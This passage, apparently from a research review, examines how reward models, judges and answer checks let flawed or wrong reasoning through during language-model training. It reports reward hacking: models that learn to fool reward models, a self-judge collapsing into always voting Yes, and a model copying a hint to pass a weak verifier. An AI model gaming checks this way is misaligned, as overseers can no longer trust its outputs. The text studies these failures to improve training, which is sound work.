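Suppose a solution to 17 × 24 correctly starts with 17 × 20 = 340 but then claims that 17 × 4 = 58, when it is 68. Of eight continuations from that false step, five add 340 and 58 and answer 398. The other three recalculate the product and reach the right answer, 408. The false step gets a soft label of 3/8 = 0.375 and a hard label of 1. A valid first step on an olympiad problem might lead to the right answer in only one of eight continuations. Its soft label would be 0.125, a third of the false step's.

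If each of K continuations independently reaches the right answer with probability q, the step gets a positive hard label with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 8, a false step gets a positive label 34% of the time when q is 5%, 57% when q is 10%, and 83% when q is 20%. Using a better model to write the continuations increases this error, because it reaches the right answer after a false step more often.

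This method works especially badly on flawed positives. The original solution reached the right answer from the false step, so at least one continuation can, and often it is an easy one. In the cube-root example, almost any continuation after the wrong decimal 3.31758 would take its whole-number part and answer 3, so the false step would probably score eight out of eight without any continuation having to correct it.

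*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) acknowledges this risk, counting a partial solution as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, "regardless of false positives". To save computation, its method looks for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. If a continuation from the midpoint reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half, so one continuation that happens to recover from earlier mistakes can make the search miss every error in the first half.

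Requiring more continuations to succeed before a step is labeled correct does not fix the labels. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven successes in eight continuations, and their reward models got worse as the threshold rose. A likely reason is that a high threshold also marks valid steps on hard problems as wrong.

They also compared reward models trained on labels from different sources. With the same 860,000 training solutions, the reward model scored 40.1 on ProcessBench using sampled labels and 46.5 using labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge. A reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled solutions scored 56.5. The gap was much wider on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The table gives the share of these in which each reward model found the error.

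| Training labels | Size of reward model | Average of four benchmarks | All 521 solutions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 7 billion | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Human annotators | 7 billion | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Sampled labels confirmed by a judge | 7 billion | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Sampled labels confirmed by a judge | 72 billion | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The published averages give the seven cases from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the last column, which counts every solution equally, is more informative. The first two reward models started from the same base model but trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, the model trained on sampled labels was too lenient. It accepted about 95% of the error-free solutions and nearly all of the flawed positives.

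For the last two reward models in the table, Zhang and colleagues also had a judge read the solutions, and kept a solution only if the judge and the sampled labels agreed on where the error was. This removes many cases where a continuation recovered from a false step, because the judge can flag a step that the sampled labels marked as correct. In a trial, about 40% of the solutions passed this filter. Even so, the largest model failed to find the error in a third of the flawed positives.

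The usual test for process reward models, best-of-N, doesn't detect whether they accept wrong reasoning. The reward model picks one of N solutions and gets credit if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. The reward model trained on sampled labels had the best result in this test, 65.9% against 64.9% for the one trained on human labels, although it was much worse at finding errors. The difference is small, but a developer who relied on this test alone would have no reason to prefer the human labels.

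Zhang and colleagues also looked at where reward models put their lowest step score, which largely determines the score of the whole solution. Four of the models from other developers put it on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these process reward models partly acted as outcome reward models. Two of the four, the EurusPRM models, derive their step scores from a model trained only on whole-solution labels. On average, one found the error in 24% of flawed positives and the other in 27%.

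### Scores that follow plausibility

Right solutions also tend to be better organised than wrong ones, so a reward model can learn to tell them apart partly by how they look. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter outcome reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and it ranked the right one higher in 98.9% of 14,181 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write convincing wrong solutions. The reward required a well-formed solution with a wrong answer, and added bonuses for a high score from the reward model and for reasoning that a judge found coherent.

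In the published example, the reward model gave a correct solution +3.21, an ordinary wrong solution −3.13, and a convincing wrong solution +3.34. This is a single illustrative case from a generator trained to score well with that same reward model, so it doesn't show how often wrong solutions outscore correct ones in normal use. The convincing solution is an accepted error, because its answer was wrong. A coherent flawed positive should be even harder to catch, since it has no wrong answer to lower its score.

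Process reward models have a similar weakness, which a model in training can learn to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a case in which researchers used GRPO to train a model to earn a high score from a process reward model. When they rephrased the model's solutions, 43% of the gain in score disappeared, even though rephrasing should leave the logic unchanged.

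Reward models may accept wrong reasoning partly because they score each solution in isolation. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that isolated scores have no common scale and are often too high for plausible wrong solutions. When they had a model compare its solutions in pairs, it picked a correct one up to 10% more often. They counted only final results, so it is unclear whether comparison would also favour sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer.

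### A model that judges its own work

A model that judges its own solutions may miss the same errors it missed while writing them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, without giving the judges an answer key. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions were their own or came from the same model family, but slightly fewer when they came from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

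Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a judge as the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and a judge accepts 90% of its right solutions. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is 3 points.

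The strongest reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing from judging their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from older Llama and Qwen models. Most of the remaining errors would then be ones that the model's own checks had already missed.

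*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect more directly, on questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, all written by those six models. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, all six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

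These experiments concern wrong final answers. Judges probably have the same blind spots for flawed positives, where the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, because there is no wrong answer to signal an invalid step they missed.

Shared blind spots limit how much a judge can help, but training one model as both judge and generator can make its responses worse. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist. The model in training wrote several responses, voted Yes or No on each checklist item, and received a reward based on the share of items that passed. Its score on IFEval, a test that checks such requirements by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

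The model can raise its expected reward by writing better responses or by voting Yes more often on the responses it already writes. Both changes come from updating the same parameters, and the reward alone doesn't favor the first. As the votes approach a uniform Yes, all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so GRPO has no learning signal. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse.

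In another of their runs, the judge was a fixed copy of the original model, and the IFEval score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it started. This weak judge had the same blind spots but neither improved nor lowered the score. The 19-point fall therefore probably came from drift as the judge was updated along with the generator.

As a remedy, the model votes more than once on each item to reduce random error. It also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. A recent response counts as a positive example for an item if at least 75% of the votes on that item were Yes, and as a negative one if at most 37.5% were. A penalty also lowers the rate of Yes votes on responses that failed the checklist as a whole but still received some Yes votes. It does not apply to fully successful responses, because the judge would then also learn to reject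 good work.

With labelled examples, a mild penalty and three votes per item, the model reached 75.6% after 100 steps. Adding its own recent responses raised this to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. With separate, larger judges, it reached 82% to 84% after 200 steps and 84% to 85% after 500. The changes to self-judging stopped the collapse but still produced only a small part of the available gain. The task was instruction following, where the judge alone decided the reward. In mathematics, with an answer check before the judge, the same drift could let through correct answers with flawed reasoning, but not wrong answers.

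### Judges that reject sound solutions

A strict judge avoids much of this leniency but can reject good solutions. FlawedPositiveBench, a benchmark Ding and colleagues built from ProcessBench solutions with right answers, measures both errors. Recall is the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 combines the two.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
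|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8% |
| FAPO's 4-billion-parameter judge | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4% |

Like Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which often flagged solutions for trivial reasons, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model flags nearly every flawed solution, but about a quarter of the solutions it flags are sound. A self-improvement loop discards these sound solutions. This matters little on an easy problem with many sound solutions, but on a hard problem it may remove the only one.

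High recall also overstates how well a judge identifies the flaw. The 72-billion-parameter model in this table, trained by Zhang and colleagues, flagged 91% of the flawed solutions but succeeded on only 66% in their test, which required finding the first wrong step. The two tests draw on the same benchmark, so the model probably flags many flawed solutions for the wrong reason.

Ding and colleagues designed the training of their own judge around this problem. They had Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters solve the problems in a training set, and kept the solutions with right answers. Qwen3-32B then looked for the first error in each one, three times, and a solution stayed in the data only if all three attempts gave the same result. This left about 85,000 labelled solutions. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they used reinforcement learning with the following reward:

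R = 1 − |t̂ − t*|/n if the judge correctly flags a flawed solution

R = 1 if it correctly accepts a sound one

R = −1 if its verdict is wrong.

Here t* is the position of the first error, t̂ is the position the judge gave, and n is the number of steps. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 4. A judge that names step 4 gets a reward of 1, one that names step 7 gets 0.7, and one that accepts the solution gets −1. With a plain yes-or-no reward, a judge could get the full reward by objecting to a harmless step in a solution whose error was elsewhere. Its verdict would then itself be a flawed positive. The extra term reduces the reward for such verdicts.

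The resulting judge slightly outperformed Qwen3-32B, which is eight times its size and produced its training labels. Training raised the judge's precision from 69% to 88% but lowered its recall from 98% to 91%. It also scored 83.3 on ProcessBench, against 82.0 for Qwen3-32B. These results show that a judge for this task doesn't have to be large if it is trained on the right skill. The judge is given the reference answer, so the results don't apply to problems without a known answer.

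Judges without an answer key can also reject a sound solution because they made a mistake when solving the problem themselves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges tend to solve the problem and compare results. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections included a mistake in the judge's own solution. *SLMJury* (2026) found that small judges sometimes rejected correct competition solutions because of uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. A training loop with such a judge would tend to discard the model's more original solutions.

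Accepting wrong solutions is still a more common error than rejecting correct ones. It accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best judges in *SLMJury*. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is an exception. Gupta and Joshi report that it accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Stronger judges and stronger generators

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The better a model was at solving problems, the harder its errors were to detect. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. Strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

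Stronger judges helped least where errors were hardest to find. On hard mathematics problems, judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which they accepted right solutions and rejected wrong ones) levelled off at about 65%, where chance is 50%. When strong models generated the solutions, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a judge than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These models are old, but some results from 2026 are similar. Dash and colleagues found that judges with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters wrongly approved 28% and 29% of unmet checklist items, respectively. Yeadon and colleagues' judges were, on average, little better than chance on physics solutions.

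*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence that judging solutions is easier than writing them, so a judge may not need to be as strong as the generator. It had three leading models write solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then judge their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because if 70% of a model's steps are correct, a judge that approves every step is also right 70% of the time.

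The finding that stronger generators make harder-to-detect errors matters for a self-improvement loop, where the generator is meant to get stronger each round. A fixed reward model might catch a shrinking share of the flaws, even if the generator also made fewer of them. This is still a conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues compared separate models and defined errors by the final answer, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

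## How filtering and repeated training change the share of flawed solutions

Premise 2 is that selection and further rounds of training do not remove flawed positives. This does not follow from the weaknesses of reward models alone, because even a lenient reward model lets few flawed positives through if the model being trained rarely writes them, and training might make them rarer still. Simple mathematics separates these effects.

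### The effect of a filter

Suppose a model's solutions to a problem are sound with probability s, reach the right answer by invalid reasoning with probability f, and end in a wrong answer with probability w. A verifier accepts the three kinds at rates a_s, a_f and a_w. Then

flawed share = f·a_f / (s·a_s + f·a_f + w·a_w).

If an answer check with a reliable key comes first, it rejects every solution with a wrong answer (a_w = 0). In an invented example, a reward model then accepts 95% of the sound solutions (a_s = 0.95) and 80% of the flawed positives (a_f = 0.80).

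| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions (s) | 70% | 5% |
| Flawed positives (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers (w) | 20% | 85% |
| Flawed share after the answer check | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Flawed share after the reward model | 10.7% | 62.7% |

The model writes flawed positives equally often on both problems, but the flawed share is about six times as high on the hard one because sound solutions are rare there.

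The reward model makes little difference in either case. With a_w = 0, the ratio of flawed to sound solutions in the accepted data is

(f/s) × (a_f/a_s).

The first factor depends on the model and the problem, and the second depends on the reward model. The second factor is 0.84 here, so the filter removes only a small part of the excess. The reward model would have to accept only about 5% of flawed positives to reduce the flawed share on the hard problem to 10%.

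Some graders are that strict. In the comparison with human annotators described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the flawed solutions and 83% of the sound ones. At those rates, the flawed share on the hard problem would fall to about 7%. The process reward model trained on sampled continuations accepted nearly all solutions of both kinds, so it would leave the share almost unchanged. Whether selection removes flawed positives therefore depends on the verifier, and premise 2 is false if the verifier is good enough.

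### The mix of easy and hard problems

The flawed share of a whole training set also depends on how many solutions come from each problem. If a developer samples the two problems above equally often and keeps every accepted solution, 18.3% of the data is flawed, because most of the accepted solutions come from the easy problem. If the developer uses the same model and verifier but keeps one accepted solution per problem, the expected share is 36.7%.

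Developers have good reason to favour hard problems, because a model learns little from problems it already solves. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a sampling scheme that draws 2 solutions per problem, then 10 more for problems with no right answer, then 100 more for those still unsolved. If 0.1% of solutions to a problem are sound and 1% reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, 112 attempts have a 71% chance of including a right answer, but ten out of eleven right answers are flawed. Repeated sampling on such problems therefore adds mostly flawed solutions to the training set.

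*AdaSTaR* (2025) found that sampling harder and more varied problems during self-training increased flawed positives by an average of 9% across four datasets, with GPT-4o as the grader. Its method therefore includes a curriculum that limits the emphasis on hard problems.

GRPO shifts weight towards hard problems even when it samples all problems equally. In a large group where a fraction p of the answers are right, each right answer has advantage √((1−p)/p), so the total upward push on right answers is proportional to √(p(1−p)). This is 0.40 for the easy problem and 0.36 for the hard one, although the easy problem has more than five times as many right answers. With only an answer check, flawed positives make up 21% of the right answers to the two problems but receive 38% of the upward push.

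### Repeated rounds of imitation

In an idealised version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each newly trained model writes sound and flawed solutions to a problem in the same proportions as in the accepted data. Each round then multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound solutions by a_f/a_s.

With only an answer check, this factor is 1, and the flawed share on the hard problem stays at 66.7% in every round. With the reward model, the share falls to 62.7% after one round and 45.9% after five, but it takes 17 rounds to get below 10%. If the reward model slightly preferred flawed positives, perhaps because they looked more polished, the share would grow just as gradually.

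In real training, unlike in the calculation, what a model learns on one problem changes its solutions to others, and a new batch can contain flaws that were not in the training data. The factor may also move towards 1 if a stronger model's errors are harder for the reward model to detect. Still, the calculation shows that if solutions are filtered only by checking their answers, training on those that pass does not favour sound solutions over flawed ones on the same problem.

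### Random errors in the reward

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected solutions, so it needs a separate analysis. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each problem as a choice among a few recurring ways of solving it, called modes, some correct and some wrong. The checker makes random errors. It accepts correct solutions at one rate (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrong ones at another (the false positive rate, FPR). The difference between the two is

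J = TPR − FPR.

In the simplest case, with one correct mode and one wrong mode, let p be the probability that the model chooses the wrong one. Under GRPO, p changes over time according to

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J > 0, wrong solutions die out.
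- If J = 0, training has no systematic effect.
- If J < 0, wrong solutions take over.

A checker that accepts 90% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Training with it should reach the same result as training with a perfect checker but take roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". A penalty for moving away from the original model makes the transition less abrupt, and p settles between 0 and 1.

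An experiment tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the test results. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
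| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy barely changed at J = 0 and collapsed when J was slightly negative, as the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether training with a noisy checker eventually catches up.

The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones. The equation explains part of the difference. At the starting accuracy, σ is 0.44 when the checker accepts 70% of wrong programs and 0.19 when it rejects 70% of correct ones, so learning starts more slowly in the first case.

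These errors are random, whereas an answer check makes the same error every time. It will always accept the cube-root solution with the wrong decimal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that such persistent errors do not average out over training, although the amount of wrongly rewarded code stayed flat in the paper's own run.

### Competition between rewarded modes

A second result from Rad and colleagues concerns modes that all earn the reward. If y_i is the share of mode i among the correct modes, its rate of change is proportional to

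y_i · (y_i − Σ_j y_j²).

Suppose three correct modes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The sum of the squared shares is 0.38, and only the first mode's share exceeds it, so that mode grows and the other two shrink. A more common mode appears in more samples and gets more of the updates, so it becomes more common still. Eventually, the mode that started with the largest share reaches 100%.

All the rewarded modes in this result are correct. But an answer check also gives flawed positives full reward, so one can infer that a flawed mode that starts out more probable than any sound one should displace the sound ones on that problem.

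The outcome depends on how common each individual method is, not on the total shares of sound and flawed solutions. On the hard problem above, suppose the 5% of sound solutions all use one method, while the 10% of flawed positives are spread over ten methods with 1% each. The sound method would come to dominate, but if the flawed positives all used the same trick, that trick would dominate instead.

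The outcome also depends on the form of the update. Rad and colleagues also describe an update that penalises distance from the current model at each step. It multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded modes by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. A constant flawed share is closer to what Ding and colleagues observed, where the share stayed near 30% throughout training while accuracy rose.

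A more basic limitation is that the theory treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters to solve every problem. Sharing parameters could help valid methods, because they are rewarded on many problems, while reasoning that succeeds by coincidence is rewarded on only a few.

### When accepted errors gain on correct solutions

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition that allows for shared parameters. It assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and a model that learns in infinitely small steps from the exact average reward. It divides responses into three groups: correct (G), wrong but accepted (H) and rejected (N).

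For each group, let v be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Let q be the share of accepted errors among accepted responses. This share grows exactly when

(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors earn part of the total reward, so a proportional part of each update promotes them. If the vectors stay the same, the term increases as accepted errors become more common, which can make them more common still.

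The first term is called correctness-to-hack leakage. The direction v_G − v_N favours correct responses over rejected ones. The term is positive if moving in that direction also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, a model might learn to return the values a test suite expects. This makes correct programs more likely, but it could raise the probability of programs that simply list those values even more. The term is negative if learning the correct method makes shortcuts less likely, and it can then outweigh the hack bias.

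In the simplest case, the model has one response of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each. The condition then reduces to p_H > p_G, so the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows if accepted errors are already more common. With flawed positives in place of accepted errors, the flawed share would grow on the hard problem above (10% flawed, 5% sound) and shrink on the easy one (10% flawed, 70% sound).

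Correct responses can become more common even as accepted errors make up a growing share of accepted responses, because total acceptance also rises. In one simulation, correctness rose when accepted errors started at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout the recorded training when they started at 50%. The reward increased even while correctness was falling.

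The condition describes a single moment. The vectors change during training, so growth now does not guarantee growth later.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

A developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell whether accepted errors are spreading. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same problems, verifier, starting model and random choices. All accepted responses are correct in one case, while some are wrong in the other.

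The first response is then identical in the two cases, and so are its reward and the resulting update. The same holds for every later response. Because the two training records are identical, an alarm that depends only on the record goes off in both cases or in neither. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to lower the probability of accepted errors without also lowering that of correct responses. Collecting more data from the same verifier does not remove either limit.

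Other means of detection may still work. Knowledge of the task can rule out one of the two cases. For example, a programmer can read an accepted program and see that it only lists the test answers. Moya and colleagues use the term "audit" for a check that reveals whether an accepted response is actually correct.

The method uses audits to adjust each update. It first finds the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect total acceptance for a very small step. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability the adjustment takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. The guarantee requires auditing essentially all accepted errors and making the correction strong enough to overcome the pressure from the reward. Auditing only some of the errors can work if the resulting correction points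 in roughly the right direction.

One experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task that made cheating easy. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and incorrect earlier ones, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model was first fine-tuned on a set of examples in which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were rejected.

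| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses even though almost all of them were wrong.

In this work, errors are wrong responses. To apply the theory to flawed reasoning, "correct" has to mean "sound", so that flawed positives take the place of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The proofs still hold because they allow any fixed definition of correctness under which the verifier accepts every correct response, and a reliable answer check accepts every sound solution.

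The experimental results do not carry over so easily. Checking a digit sequence is simple, but auditing a solution for soundness requires someone to judge its reasoning, and human graders sometimes disagree. Inaccurate audits weaken the correction. A growing share of flawed solutions also would not by itself lower the number of right answers on the training problems, so the damage would have to appear elsewhere, for example on new problems.

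### Why answer rewards might favour sound reasoning

The main counter-argument to premise 2 is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding correct answers therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even if no one checks the steps.

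The central assumption, called the Logic Prior, is that α > β, where α is the probability of a right answer given sound reasoning and β is the probability given unsound reasoning. This assumption is based on the knowledge and logic that a model acquires in its initial training on text.

If a fraction c of the solutions has sound reasoning, the average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting this average and dividing by σ gives the average advantages in a large group:

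sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ.

The first is positive and the second is negative whenever α > β and the group contains both kinds of reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude that each update makes sound reasoning more likely. They also expect the gap between α and β to widen as the model improves, which would strengthen the effect.

The theory of Rad and colleagues has the same structure. If "sound" replaces "correct", α is the true positive rate, β is the false positive rate, and α − β is J.

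In the hard problem above, 5% of solutions are sound, 10% are flawed positives and 85% have wrong answers. Sound solutions have an advantage of +2.38. Unsound reasoning has an average advantage of −0.13, as the theorem predicts, but this average combines −0.42 for each wrong answer with +2.38 for each flawed positive. GRPO discourages unsound reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer. Once wrong answers disappear from a problem, all advantages are zero, so any flawed positives stay.

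The conclusion that sound reasoning always becomes more likely needs a further assumption about how the model updates. The simplest case from Moya and colleagues has 30% sound solutions, 60% flawed positives and 10% wrong answers. α is 1 and β is 0.86, so the Logic Prior holds, and the average advantage of sound reasoning is positive. Yet a small update makes a sound solution less likely, because the flawed response is twice as common, so its score rises twice as fast and it takes probability from the sound one. The theorem is correct about average advantages, but it does not guarantee that sound reasoning becomes more likely or that the flawed share of accepted solutions falls.

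### The evidence from CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning improves in practice. Yue and colleagues had found earlier that an untrained model often catches up with its trained version under pass@k when k is large. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the untrained model's successes were lucky guesses.

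One example asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 with its diagonals meeting at the origin. The untrained model assumed the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. The right answer is 480.

Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. If D of G sampled solutions pass both tests, then

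CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K solutions from n. Suppose 0.01% of a model's solutions to a problem are sound and 1% are flawed positives. With 1,024 attempts, pass@k is almost 100%, while CoT-Pass@K is about 10%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems with an answer check. They had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning in each solution three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts to be favourable. They also checked many of the verdicts by hand.

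On AIME 2024 and 2025, the untrained model caught up with the trained one under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen2.5-32B's training data was collected.

The advantage was much less clear elsewhere. On the easier benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC23, the untrained model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning, given enough attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Reinforcement learning also gave no clear advantage in mathematics at large K to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Wen and colleagues suspect that this model already had most of the reasoning skills a model can learn from answer rewards.

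They then repeated the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model and tracked its solutions to the training problems. Sound reasoning became more common among correct answers from the early steps onwards. This is the most direct evidence against premise 2, because the verifier checked only the answers.

The improvement was incomplete. After 400 steps, the model answered many training problems correctly almost every time, but for these problems the median share of right answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. With almost no wrong answers left, GRPO was unlikely to remove the remaining flaws. These results are somewhat uncertain because the model may have partly learned to write solutions in which the judge finds no errors.

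### When the advantage of sound reasoning disappears

Wen and colleagues point out that the Logic Prior can fail because a model may have learned false facts or biases that still lead to right answers, and answer rewards could then reinforce these flaws. They suspect that this contributed to the poor readability and language mixing in the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone.

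Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a similar assumption for individual steps. In their model, training uses only accepted solutions. A choice at one step becomes more likely, on average, if

P(accepted | the model makes that choice) / P(accepted | it does not) > 1.

Training can converge to a flawed method even when a better one exists. In a small example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two digits. The verifier always accepts 1, 1, and it accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. The right method is to write 1 both times, and the model initially writes 1 at each step with probability p. If its first digit is 1, the verifier accepts with probability p. If its first digit is 2, the verifier accepts with probability (1 − p)/2. A first digit of 1 is therefore accepted more often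 only if p > 1/3. Below that, the starting model follows a first 1 with a second 1 too rarely, and training converges to 2, 2, which passes half the time.

The advantage of the right step can also be too small to matter. Barzilai and colleagues derive a lower bound of (1 − λ)/λ for this advantage, where λ is the probability that a wrong step still leads to an accepted answer. The bound is 1 when λ is 0.5 and about 0.11 when λ is 0.9. The wrong decimal in the cube-root solution does not affect the answer, so λ is close to 1 and the bound is close to 0. A reward based on the answer does almost nothing to discourage this error on that problem, although it might on another where the same mistake changes the answer.

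The pressure also disappears if the answer does not depend on the written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 tasks. They measured how much the final answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and tracking the change in the answer's probability. This dependence fell on 19 tasks. On 17 of the 40 tasks, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

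Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both were low after training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning was probably unnecessary. Low scores show that a model can learn to answer correctly while its written reasoning becomes less useful, but they do not show that the steps were invalid.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a related experiment on problems that combine images and text. Answer rewards raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the share of responses whose reasoning was inconsistent with the answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

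Hard problems are the most important exception for a self-improvement loop. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that small models solved less than 10% of the time before GRPO training. Of the problems a model answered correctly at least once during training, about half showed lasting improvement. Accuracy on the rest was still below 10% when training ended.

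GPT-5-mini then scored the reasoning behind correct answers. The scores were substantially lower on problems that the model being trained failed to learn, and the gap widened as its reasoning on the other problems improved. One problem it failed to learn was to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The region is a prism with volume 32. The model described it as a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256, and divided by 8 to get 32.

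Chen and colleagues gave the model more right answers by reusing earlier successes, so that each group of eight contained exactly one, but the gap between the two sets of problems remained. They attribute the gap to how the model represents these problems, so flawed reasoning may be a symptom of that representation as well as a cause of the gap. The average tendency described by Wen and colleagues does not extend to these problems.

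## What a model learns from a flawed solution

In one problem, the task is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution by one of Google's Gemma models that reaches the right answer, 9. The model counts the three choices that contain both mathematics courses, counts the same three twice more under different descriptions, and adds 3 + 3 + 3.

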